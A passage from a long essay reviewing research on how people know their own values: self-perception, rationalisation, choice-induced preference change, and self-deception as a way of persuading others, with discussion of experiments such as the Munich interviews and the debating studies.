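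The experiments suggest that people assume by default that others plan their actions, and consider habit when something reminds them of it. This resembles Bostock's description of a rational self-image with patches for irrationality, except that the participants were judging other people and some of their patches were fairly good. They knew, for example, that people rely more on habit when they are rushed. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute actions to habit less often than they should, but call their evidence circumstantial.

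### Turning the model on oneself

In *Self-Perception* (1967), the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people learn about their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, by observing what they do and in what circumstances, and inferring what they must think. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) illustrates Bem's idea with someone who notices her furtive glances and flushed cheeks and concludes that she is falling in love. The paper treats rationalisation as roughly inverse planning applied to one's own past actions.

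Bem used the idea to reinterpret an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, in which students did an hour of tedious tasks and were then paid either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students paid 1 dollar rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid 20 did. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant feeling that arises when people's acts and attitudes conflict. He argued that a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so the students relieved the feeling by coming to believe what they had said. Bem described the situation to outside observers, who also judged that the student paid 1 dollar had liked the tasks more. The observers had told no lie, so they had no such feeling to relieve. They could reason that a student who praised the tasks for 1 dollar probably meant it, since only the larger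 payment was likely to be a reason to lie.

Bem showed that the inference could produce the result, but not that the students made it. Later experiments found, from people's own reports and physiological measures, that acting against one's attitudes is unpleasant, so Festinger's explanation survived. People may well both feel this discomfort and make the inference.

In *How we know our own minds*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) argued that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the capacity they use to read other minds. He thinks people have introspective access to what they see and to the images and words that pass through their minds, meaning that they know of these without inferring them from their own behaviour. But he thinks they have no such access to their beliefs, desires and decisions. On his account, a woman who hears herself think "I must ring my mother"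 must interpret the sentence to know that she has decided to ring, as she would if someone else had spoken it. She does so quickly and without noticing. She simply has more evidence in her own case, because nobody else can hear her inner speech.

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, supports this with experiments in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. For example, students who strongly opposed higher tuition fees wrote in favour of them. The experimenters led some to think that they had little choice, perhaps by reminding them that they had agreed to take part. Others signed a statement that they were writing freely. The two groups typically argued equally well, but only the students who thought they had chosen freely later reported a different attitude to fees. The change was often large.

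On Carruthers's reading, the student's mind-reading system interprets her as having freely done something bad, and she feels bad. When she gets the questionnaire, she tries out possible answers in her head and gives the one that feels right. That answer makes her essay look harmless, so she reports that she doesn't much mind higher fees, and her bad feeling goes away. If the experimenters instead ask first how important the issue is, students say it isn't very important, although they had rated it highly weeks earlier, and then report as much opposition to higher fees as ever.

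Carruthers argues that if the students could look up what they believed, they would know that their answer was a lie, which ought to make them feel worse. He also doubts that they changed their minds before answering, because their attitudes change only if somebody gives them a chance to express one, and he sees no plausible way for a question about fees to create a new belief about fees. This is the weakest step in the argument, because anyone who thinks that people often construct their preferences while answering will find it natural for a question to create an attitude.

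Some philosophers accept that people interpret themselves in cases like these but hold that at other times they know their thoughts directly. Carruthers replies that nobody has explained when people do one and when they do the other in a way that fits all the data. The students were answering a plain question about an opinion they already held, so if direct access ever worked, it should have worked there.

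He also explains why self-knowledge feels direct. He thinks the mind-reading system contains two shortcuts: if someone thinks she is in a certain mental state, then she is, and if she thinks she isn't, then she isn't. When she listens to other people, she knows that they may be lying or joking, and if in doubt she stops to consider what they meant. When she listens to her own inner speech, the shortcuts keep her from doubting her first interpretation, so she accepts it without noticing that she has interpreted anything. Bostock's essay needs a similar explanation but doesn't have one, because people's values don't usually feel to them like guesses.

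One reply to Carruthers's essay raises a difficulty about how people could start interpreting themselves. If a woman hears "fees should not rise" in her head, this is evidence of what she believes only if her inner speech usually matches her beliefs. To have learned that it does, she would need some other way of knowing her beliefs. Carruthers could answer that she never had to learn it because the assumption is built into the system. Another point in the same reply is that mistakes about oneself don't show that self-knowledge is no better than knowledge of others. That would require people to be wrong about themselves about as often as they are about others. Comparisons between self-knowledge and knowledge of others in children and in people with autism or schizophrenia are also relevant to the theory, but they have been hard to interpret.

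Even if Carruthers is right, he supports only half of Bostock's view. The students he discusses do oppose higher fees but misreport it, so their interpreting system is wrong about an attitude they actually have. Carruthers also accepts that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable. A woman who learns that she loves gardening by interpreting herself might still really love it.

People may instead apply to others a model they formed of themselves. *Humans interpreting humans*, an essay on how people agree about each other's preferences, suggests that individuals tend to assess others with the same mental processes they use to assess themselves. Gershman and colleagues suggest that, because planning often takes conscious attention and habit often doesn't, people may notice the plans behind their own actions, miss the habits, and then expect others to be planners too. If so,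 the mistake would begin in people's model of themselves, and the need to predict rivals could not explain it.

### Whether the evolutionary reasons hold up

The best formal support for part of Bostock's story comes from economics. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson (2016) model a population whose members repeatedly play short games. One player moves, another replies, and the two moves decide the outcome. New outcomes keep appearing, so the players keep meeting games they have never played. The second player chooses whichever available outcome she prefers, so the first player has to predict her choice.

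Some players who move first treat every game as a separate case and learn how the other player behaves in it only by playing it. Others understand that people have preferences, and learn those preferences from the choices they see. The second method needs much less experience. Suppose each player has two moves, so that a game has four possible endings, each a different outcome from a set of 20. There are more than 14,000 such games, even if mirror images count as the same game, but only 190 pairs of outcomes for the other player to rank. Someone who has seen the other player choose fish over fruit in one game can predict the same choice in another. Players who learn preferences outcompete the rest when new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate. When outcomes arrive very slowly, both kinds of player have time to learn, and when they arrive too fast, neither does.

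This supports Bostock's point that ascribing preferences saves effort, although here it reduces the experience needed rather than the computation. In a familiar situation, it would be even easier to expect people to do what they did last time. Ascribing preferences is useful when the situation is new. But the players in the model have stable preferences, so their success shows why it would be useful to recognise preferences that exist, and gives no reason to see them where there are none. If human ancestors had behaved like Alexander's robot, trying to learn their preferences would have helped nobody. Insofar as Robalino and Robson are right about why people ascribe preferences, their model suggests that people were consistent enough for this to work.

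The argument from minimax is weaker. Minimax is a sound rule for zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The opponent's best move is then also the worst one for the player, so it makes no difference whether she assumes that he is competent or that he is out to harm her. In other games this matters a great deal. Suppose two hunters can hunt a stag together or catch hares alone. The table gives one hunter's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

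| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| She hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| She hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

If she prepares for the worst, she hunts hare, because that guarantees her 3 while the stag might leave her with nothing. Two hunters who reason like this get 3 each when they could have had 4. A competent partner who expected her to hunt the stag would hunt it too. Hominid politics presumably involved allies as well as rivals, and anyone who treated every ally as an opponent would have lost much of the benefit of cooperating.

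Even in chess, minimax is not always the best way to beat a fallible opponent. A player in a lost position loses to perfect play whatever she does, so minimax gives her no reason to choose one move over another, although against a human she would do better to set a trap.

People don't seem to assume that their opponents are as capable as possible, either. Rosemarie Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) reports an experiment in which each participant picked a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average won a prize. Somebody who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. If she expects the others to pick 33, she picks 22, and if she expects them to pick 22, she picks 15. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, which she should pick if she thinks everyone else is a perfect reasoner who assumes the same about her. The average guess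 in the first round was about 37. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fitted the data from many games. In their model, each player supposes that nobody else has reasoned as far as she has, which is roughly the opposite of Bostock's default.

Players take only a few steps of reasoning partly because they can't attribute to others reasoning that hasn't occurred to them. These players were also right not to assume perfect reasoning, because a guess of 0 would usually have lost. But they did assume that the others were trying to win. So the guessing games are evidence against Bostock's claim about how capable people assume their rivals to be, but not against the claim that people see each other as having beliefs and wants.

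The remaining argument is that overestimating a threat is the less harmful mistake. Suppose a woman loses 20 units of utility if a schemer catches her off guard, and 1 unit if she guards against a harmless man. She should be on her guard whenever the probability that a man is a schemer exceeds 1 in 21, but she can do that while correctly believing that he is probably harmless. The difference in losses justifies caution, and it would justify a false belief only in someone who could not be cautious without one. Caution can also do more harm than Bostock allows, if it drives away a man who would have been a good ally.

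A person gains no protection from overestimating how consistently she pursues her own goals. The argument that the model saves effort applies more easily to the self, because a mind that already has a method for predicting others can use it on itself with little extra effort. But in Bostock's account, the method saves effort because the observer runs her own utility-maximising procedure on the other person's wants and knowledge. Someone who can do that has a working planner, and whenever she uses it to make her own choices, a self-model made of beliefs and values would describe something real.

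## The view that invented reasons improve later decisions

The psychologist Fiery Cushman assumes that people can plan, choosing actions based on their beliefs and desires. But instincts, habits and social norms also lead people to act without reasoning. He proposes that the mind invents beliefs and desires that would have justified those actions, adopts them, and plans better as a result. If he is right, people are often mistaken about why they acted, but these mistakes give them values that they use in later decisions.

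### What a jump can teach

Suppose a woman who has never heard that snakes can be venomous sees one and instinctively jumps back. When she later asks herself why, she concludes that she must think snakes are dangerous, or must want to keep away from them. She had no such belief or desire when she jumped, but once she has adopted one, she can use it to plan. She can wear boots in long grass and stop her son from picking up a snake, which instinct alone would not have led her to do.

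She might instead have concluded that snakes shoot crossbows, since that would also explain the jump. Cushman's answer is that she interprets herself roughly as an onlooker does in inverse planning, so her existing beliefs count too. Suppose that before she jumps she thinks there is a 10% chance that snakes are dangerous. Someone who thought them dangerous would jump back 90% of the time, and someone who thought them harmless 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

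$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{jump}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.67$$

If she initially gave the crossbows a one-in-a-million chance, the same calculation raises it to only about seven in a million.

Her explanation of the jump is wrong, because instinct would have made her jump whatever she believed. The onlooker at the orange tree who never considered habit made the same mistake. But her conclusion about snakes may still be sound. Suppose instinct makes people jump back from 90% of the dangerous animals they meet and 5% of the harmless ones. Someone who knew that the jump was instinctive would then do the same calculation and arrive at 0.67. Cushman calls such invented reasons a "useful fiction", but they are useful only if the instinct distinguishes dangerous animals from harmless ones about as well as an informed person would. If it made people jump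 at random, she would become just as confident about snakes without learning anything.

Cushman's example of a norm comes from Fiji, where taboos forbid pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for foetuses and infants, although the taboos also cover some harmless related species. Cushman thinks most mothers avoid these foods only because of the norm. If a mother explains her own behaviour by supposing that the fish are dangerous, she can conclude that she shouldn't touch them, give them to her baby or feed them to sick people. She could also come to believe they are dangerous by watching other mothers and assuming that they know something she doesn't. Cushman regards this as the same inference she makes from her own behaviour, applied to other people.

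Dahl and Waltzer (2020), in *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive*, a commentary published with Cushman's article, dispute this example. They note that most of the mothers told researchers they thought the foods were risky for their children, and many gave further reasons, such as other people's disapproval. Dahl and Waltzer conclude that the mothers had reasons for what they did. But mothers would say the same whether they had already rationalised the taboo or had heard about the danger when they learned it. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know whether the belief or the abstinence came first.

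Habits are harder for the theory to explain, because people form habits and beliefs from the same experiences. Someone who habitually switches on the light presumably already knows what the switch does. Cushman replies that people forget the facts but keep the habits, or form habits without noticing the facts. He also thinks that habits contain information about what is worth aiming for. When a chess player wins, the moves that led to the win become more habitual, whereas when she plans, she can look only a limited number of moves ahead. A tennis player may rush to the net after serving because this has won her points before. If she explains the rush as a way of catching her opponent off balance, she gains an intermediate goal that she can use in planning other points.

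Berthelette and Kalbach (2020), in *Means and ends of habitual action*, doubt that people rationalise habits at all. When a woman switches on the light out of habit and it helps her to see, she doesn't have to invent a reason, because she wanted to see all along. When she does it in a room where a baby is sleeping, she says that she forgot about the baby instead of inventing a reason. This seems right about the light switch, but less so about the tennis player, who may never have thought about why she was rushing to the net.

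Cushman compares this to arithmetic. Most people remember that 25 + 25 is 50 but have to calculate 26 + 52. Remembering is quick and calculating is flexible, so it helps to convert knowledge from one form into the other. Practice turns plans into habits, and rationalisation does the reverse by turning a tendency to act into a belief or a desire.

If people acted only on sound reasoning or by mistake, rationalisation would only do harm. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. If he decides that he never wanted cookies, or that they must be in the living room, he has turned a slip into a false belief. The theory therefore depends on many acts being neither reasoned nor mistaken. Cushman also expects people not to rationalise obvious errors. A man who jumps away from a rubber snake will probably attribute the jump to a reflex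 and won't start to fear rubber snakes.

### Finding a value and making one

In Bem's theory of self-perception, people learn what they already think by watching what they do. The woman in Cushman's example has no existing opinion about snakes to discover, so she invents one, and it then affects what she does.

The side module in Alexander's robot has no influence on the laser, so its conclusions change nothing. In Cushman's account, the module is in effect connected to the laser. A robot built that way would decide that it hated blue and then start shooting at hologram projectors. Bostock asks why people can identify values in themselves if nothing in them works that way. Cushman's account gives a different answer, which is that something in them may come to work that way partly because they think it does.

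The theory also explains why people would see too much reason in behaviour. A woman who attributes her jump to instinct is right but learns nothing about snakes, whereas attributing it to a belief gives her a belief that is probably true. People who interpret behaviour in order to learn from it will tend to find reasons even where there are none, in other people's behaviour as well as their own. Cushman mentions, as a sign of this bias, that demonstrations of automatic behaviour often surprise lay audiences, whereas demonstrations of rational behaviour don't. His exception for obvious errors also fits the answers people gave about the jammed door knob.

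But people could learn from their instincts without misunderstanding them. A woman who knows that she jumped by instinct, and that instincts usually protect people, can conclude that snakes are probably dangerous. The calculation above gives the same answer whether or not she misunderstands why she jumped. The fiction's advantage must be that it is simpler. In another of Cushman's examples, an infant who pulls back from a steep drop knows nothing about natural selection, but might still conclude that heights are dangerous. This explanation is plausible, though it makes the bias a shortcut that better-informed people would not need.

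### Does choosing change what people want?

The theory requires that people's acts change what they want. The classic evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1956, now known as the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate several goods, choose between two that they like about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rate everything again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

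The standard explanation is the discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance. After a woman chooses a toaster over a radio, the radio's attractions and the toaster's faults bother her, and she feels better once she thinks better of the toaster and worse of the radio. Cushman would add that habit and other non-rational influences help decide such close choices, so she can learn something from how she chose.

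Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings could move apart like this even if nobody's preferences had changed, because ratings are noisy. Suppose each item is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6 to a woman, and each time she rates one, she is equally likely to rate it one point too high or one point too low. An item she rates 5 may then be worth either 4 or 6 to her. Suppose she rates both the toaster and the radio 5, then picks the one that is actually worth more to her, choosing at random if they are equal. There are four equally likely cases.

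| True values (toaster, radio) | True value of the one she picks | True value of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6, 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Her errors cancel out on average, so when she rates the items again, we should expect 5.5 for the one she picked and 4.5 for the other. Her first ratings were equal and we now expect them to differ by a point, although she values the items as she did before. Her choice gave the experimenter information that her first ratings did not.

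Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that Chen and Risen's general proof is incorrect as stated, although a narrower version of the result can still be proved. The example above doesn't rely on that proof, and an experimenter can't tell from the ratings alone whether her participants are like the woman in the example.

One way round the problem is to have some participants rate everything twice before choosing. In the example, their second ratings would also differ by a point, so only a larger difference among people who chose before rating everything again would show that choosing had changed anything. Another way is to make sure that preferences can't guide the choice.

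Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, took the second approach. Their participants rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 (unhappy to go there) to 6 (extremely happy). The experimenters told them that the study was about subliminal decisions, and that pairs of destinations would appear too briefly for them to see. In fact, only nonsense symbols appeared, for two thousandths of a second. Participants pressed a button for left or right, then saw the names of two destinations with a star above the one they had supposedly picked. In about three-quarters of the pairs, they had rated both destinations the same. At the end they rated all 80 again.

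The 21 participants in the analysis rated the destinations they had "chosen" higher than before, by an average of about 0.08 points, or roughly half a standard deviation of the change across participants. Their ratings of the rejected destinations didn't change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 other people, a computer openly made the choice, and neither destination's ratings changed. One of these experiments included the nonsense symbols, because they resembled the symbols that stand in for swear words and might have provoked an emotional response in the first experiment.

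Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here, because a blind button press can't reveal a preference. The evidence is thin, though. Only the rise for the chosen destinations was statistically significant. The more direct test, which compares the change for chosen destinations with the change for rejected ones, narrowly missed significance. The choices were also hypothetical. Cushman says preference changes like these look like "gross errors", but Dahl and Waltzer object that a person who rates a place 5.08 instead of 5.00 is very happy to go there either way. They also point out that nobody checked whether the participants had invented any reasons. Sharot and colleagues mention an earlier study in which children and capuchin monkeys changed their preferences after blind choices, so the change presumably doesn't require inventing reasons.

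The sham-choice results don't show whether Cushman or Bem is right, either. The experimenters had in effect told a participant that her unconscious mind preferred Greece to Thailand. If she believed them, she may have raised her rating of Greece because she thought she had learned something about herself. Cushman says that in free-choice experiments people also choose the same item more often afterwards, which would suggest that they have a new preference and not just a new opinion of themselves. But this evidence has the same weakness as the ratings. The woman in the example would pick the same item again because it was worth more to her from the start.

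Some experiments that avoid this problem still show an effect, and others don't. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combines the results of free-choice studies designed to exclude the artefact and concludes that the effect is real. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) criticises the earlier evidence that merely choosing something makes people want it more, even when the choice contained no information about their preferences. It reports a large, preregistered online experiment with incentives that found no such effect, at least for decisions under risk. But Johansson et al. (2013) report that people's later preferences shifted after an experimenter secretly swapped what they had chosen.

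These results may be compatible. Someone who compares two holidays before choosing may notice things she had overlooked and change her mind. A blind or meaningless choice gives her no chance to do this. But if her preference changes during the comparison, it changes because she thought about the holidays, whereas Cushman's argument requires it to change because of what she did.

### Essays against one's own opinion

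The other main evidence comes from induced-compliance experiments, in which experimenters get people to act against their own attitudes. In one example, students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees. According to dissonance theory, students who felt they had no choice changed their attitudes less because they could blame the essay on the experimenter and so felt less discomfort.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated such an experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study in which 30 students, ten in each condition, wrote essays about a proposed alcohol ban on campus. The effect in that study was 2.4 standard deviations. Two later meta-analyses of the paradigm put the typical effect at 0.81 and 0.51 standard deviations, still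 large for social psychology. In the replication, some participants wrote against their own opinion after being reminded that they were free to refuse, some were told to write against it, and others freely wrote about something neutral.

The replication found no significant difference in attitude between people who chose to write against their own opinion and people who were told to. The study was large enough that it was very unlikely to miss an effect as large as either meta-analysis had reported. People who wrote against their own opinion did, however, end up with different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay. Sleegers et al. (2024) replied to other researchers' comments on the result in *When replication fails*, arguing that small samples were very common in the older research and that its reliability was in serious doubt.

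This is a problem for Bem and Cushman as well as for dissonance theory, because they too should expect the freedom to refuse to matter. If a woman infers her opinions from what she does, she should infer much less from an essay that someone told her to write, because the instruction already explains why she wrote it. The result also weakens Carruthers's argument that people lack direct access to their attitudes, since he relied on experiments of this kind. Perhaps the reminder failed to make people feel much freer. But people who spend time thinking up arguments for a position find some of them convincing, which is an ordinary explanation for the effect that remains.

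So there is some evidence that acts change preferences, but it is weaker than it looked when Cushman published his theory in 2020.

### Objections to the theory

Even if acts do change preferences, the theory still assumes a planner that uses those preferences. The woman who decides that snakes are dangerous must already want not to be hurt, or her new belief would give her no reason to keep away. Cushman can explain how she acquires further beliefs and desires, but not why she has any in the first place. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, complain in *The rationale of rationalization* (2020) that he leaves it unclear whether beliefs and desires are real or part of the fiction. If they are real, the self-model is at least partly true before any rationalising begins. Otherwise, Cushman must explain what it means to adopt a belief or desire.

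Dahl and Waltzer think people mostly act for the reasons they give. They cite interviews in which 81% of participants said it would be wrong to push one person to his death to save five others, and nearly half of these gave as a reason that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that the victim had tried to kill the five, only 27% thought it was wrong to push him. So the reason people gave affected their judgement. This is good evidence that people can identify what matters to them in a moral question, though it concerns opinions about an imaginary case and not the habits and instincts Cushman has in mind. Dahl and Waltzer accept that people may rationalise when they struggle to decide between similar options. On their view, rationalisation might help explain how a woman comes to love one of two similar jobs, but not why she loves her children.

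Several commentators worry about what people learn from bad acts. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (Ellis and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a newsstand cashier who accidentally gives Dana 20 dollars in change instead of 1. Dana tells herself that someone who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that the cashier sold her a damp one last week, and she keeps the money. If she had seen anyone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong. As the calculation about the snake shows, her behaviour contains no information about fairness, because she would have wanted the money just as much whether or not it was fair to keep it. Yet she comes away with a principle she may use to excuse herself next time.

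Cushman's definition covers only reasons that people invent after acting, and Dana found hers beforehand. Cushman also accepts that rationalisation sometimes does harm, and claims only that it is beneficial on average. D'Cruz (2020), in *Rationalization and self-sabotage*, replies that this is an empirical conjecture. He describes a man who hides his credit card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would cause her unbearable anxiety. If the man believes this, he may lose a marriage that he wants to keep. To know whether Cushman is right, we would need to know how often rationalisation helps, as it does with the snake, and how often it harms, as it does with the debt. Brody and Costa (2020), in *Rationalization is a suboptimal defense mechanism associated with clinical and forensic problems*, collect studies that link rationalisation to shoplifting, alcohol abuse and genocide.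 These studies don't show its average effect either, because people who have done harm have more to excuse.

Better decisions may also not benefit the person who makes them, since Cushman explicitly means decisions that increase biological fitness. An instinct to retaliate may have protected people's ancestors from rivals, but a woman who concludes from an outburst at work that she values getting even may lose her job.

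Rationalisation could also be useful without teaching people anything true. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2020), in *Cognitive dissonance processes serve an action-oriented adaptive function*, accept Cushman's account for cases in which people have no firm attitude beforehand. When people do have one, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones think that reducing dissonance helps them commit to their choices. A man who can't stop wondering whether he should have taken another job will do his own badly, so he is better off thinking that he chose well, even if the other job was slightly better. The two accounts differ about a man who picks his holiday by sticking a pin in a map. No instinct, habit or norm guided the pin, so on Cushman's account he has nothing to learn from where it landed. If rationalisation only has to commit him to his choice, he should come to like the place anyway, and Sharot and colleagues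 suspect that people do become more committed to choices like this.

In *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, Altay and Mercier (2020) argue that people invent reasons mainly because others will judge them. If so, the reasons have to sound acceptable but needn't improve anyone's decisions.

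## The view that self-descriptions serve to persuade and reassure others

If people invent reasons because others will judge them, a person's description of herself can help her in two ways. It can persuade listeners that she is abler or kinder than she is. It can also let them know what she is likely to do, so they can safely make plans with her. A flattering description may persuade people even if it is false, as long as they never find out, but she has to live up to a description for it to keep reassuring them.

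### Persuading others by persuading oneself

Suppose a man applying for a job at a charity says that he has always cared about poverty. If he is lying, he may give himself away. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* lists three signs of lying described by the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers. Liars may be nervous because they fear what will happen if they are caught. They may seem rehearsed because they are trying to hide their nerves. Lying also takes mental effort, because they have to suppress the truth and make up something plausible. If the man believes what he is saying, he has none of these problems.

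Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. They add that people may punish a deceiver less if he has also deceived himself, and that those who think too well of themselves show more confidence than they should, which brings many social advantages. They explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by proposing that mental processes are partly separate, so that someone's conscious memories or attitudes can differ from his unconscious ones.

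The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber also think that people persuade themselves because they need to persuade others, but they regard the self-persuasion as a side effect. They proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. Someone who has to defend a position looks mainly for arguments that support it, so she finds more arguments for it than against it and ends up convinced. On this view, her conviction need not make her any more persuasive.

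The psychologist Robert Kurzban compares the conscious self to a government's press secretary, who explains policies without deciding them and may do this better if nobody tells her the embarrassing facts. Likewise, the part of the mind that explains a person's behaviour to others may lack information about what caused it. The module in Alexander's robot also describes a machine that it doesn't control, but its descriptions don't serve to impress anyone, and its mistake is just a bad guess. If Kurzban's comparison is right, people's mistakes about themselves should mostly make them look good.

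### The Munich interviews

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they expect to have to persuade someone. In Munich, 288 participants took a ten-minute intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn 15 euros by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had scored among the top two in their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates.

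The average estimate was 62.0% among those who expected an interview and 57.8% among the rest. Only half of the participants could be in the top two, so both groups were overconfident. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and no longer so if the analysis left out one participant who had given an estimate of 5%. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. The desire to persuade therefore seems to increase overconfidence, but people were also overconfident when nobody had told them about any interviews.

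The first experiment also tested whether being confident helps people. Before the interviews, a computer showed each contestant a black ball as good news about the test or a red ball as bad news. The colour was wrong a quarter of the time, so luck alone made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well. Each contestant then sat opposite four employers in turn and told each one in a single sentence how likely he thought it was that he had finished in the top two.

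When luck raised a contestant's private confidence by one percentage point, the employers' estimate of his chances rose by about a third of a point. More confident contestants also tended to state higher numbers, but confidence still had an effect after Schwardmann and van der Weele allowed for this. The employers were apparently also responding to how the contestants looked or sounded, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect. Other employers received a short lesson in spotting lies, but too few of the contestants they met had seen a ball of the wrong colour for the results to be informative.

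Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. Participants could look for information about how they had done, and they searched in ways likely to bring good news. This suggests one way people can deceive themselves without hiding a truth they already know. Expecting to persuade raised their confidence by about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with about 0.31 in Munich. These participants persuaded in writing, so readers could not see signs of nervousness. Von Hippel and Trivers would therefore predict a smaller effect, although the two studies differed in other ways too.

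### Debaters on random sides

A person's estimate of her test score is a belief about herself, but it is little evidence of what she values. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, came closer to measuring values at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater a side of the motion. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and completed one survey just before speaking and another after the hour-long debate.

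For example, one debate was on a motion to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Such a result would help the side supporting the motion. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Finally, they chose one of nine ways to divide real money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a group campaigning for freedom of movement.

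The table shows how far apart the two sides were on each measure. For comparison, it also shows the difference between debaters whose left-wing or right-wing politics matched the motion and those whose politics didn't.

| Measure | Assigned side, before | Assigned side, after | Politics, before | Politics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
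| Confidence in the case (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Choice of charity (steps out of nine) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Debaters who spent 15 minutes preparing a randomly assigned position believed more of the facts that supported it and were more confident in its case. They could win money for accurate answers, but raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on this bias. More experienced debaters were less biased only about the facts, with a gap of about 4 points compared with 10 among the rest. Tournament judges expected debaters to persuade themselves in this way and overestimated the effect on factual beliefs.

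The charity results are much less clear. Before the debate, the two sides did not differ significantly in how they divided the money, but debaters' own politics made a significant difference. Afterwards, the sides differed significantly, by a fifth of a step, and the difference between political camps had almost disappeared. Schwardmann and colleagues had earlier reported, using only the first two tournaments, which took place in person, that attitudes shifted as well as factual beliefs. At the two later tournaments, held online, the charity question showed no effect before the debate, perhaps because it was the last and most complicated item on the survey and debaters were short of time.

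Donations are also an imperfect measure of values. A debater who gives less to a campaign for free movement may care less about people's freedom to move, or may now believe that free movement benefits people less. So the debates are good evidence that having to persuade others changes people's beliefs, but only weak evidence that it changes what they want.

These studies don't settle whether von Hippel and Trivers or Mercier and Sperber are right. As Mercier and Sperber would expect, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for an estimated 44% of the effect on confidence, but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. Von Hippel and Trivers would expect debaters who believe their case to argue it better. Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to fit the side they later received got slightly higher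 scores from the judges, but the evidence for this was marginal. The Munich interviews fit von Hippel and Trivers somewhat better, because the contestants only had to state a number, though they may still have started looking for reasons to think they had done well.

McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, point out that self-deceivers often don't truly believe what they say. If the man at the charity interview has to keep repeating that he cares about poverty, and half knows that he doesn't, he could still give himself away. McKay and colleagues suggest that such people are self-signalling, which roughly means acting to give themselves evidence that they are the kind of person they would like to be. On this view, the man is also trying to convince himself. The debaters probably did change their beliefs, since they gave their estimates on a survey and lost money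 if they were wrong.

### Being a partner others can rely on

Persuasion may get someone a job or a vote, but people also need partners, and partners want to know how the other person will act. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help provide this assurance by committing people to acts that would not otherwise be in their interest.

Suppose Anna is thinking of going into business with Ben. If she declines, each gets 1. If she accepts and Ben is honest, each gets 3. If he cheats her, he gets 5 and she loses 2. If Ben cares only about money, he will cheat, so Anna should decline. But suppose he would feel so guilty about cheating that it would be as bad for him as losing 3. Cheating is then worth only 5 − 3 = 2 to him, less than the 3 he gets from honesty, so he will be honest. If Anna knows this, she accepts, and Ben's capacity for guilt leaves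 him better off, with 3 rather than 1.

Of course, anybody can claim to have a conscience. If Anna can't tell who means it, and thinks that the probability that Ben is honest is $q$, she should accept only if

$$3q - 2(1-q) > 1,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 0.6. Frank's answer is that emotions show in people's faces and behaviour in ways that are hard to fake, so those who have a conscience can be recognised often enough for it to pay.

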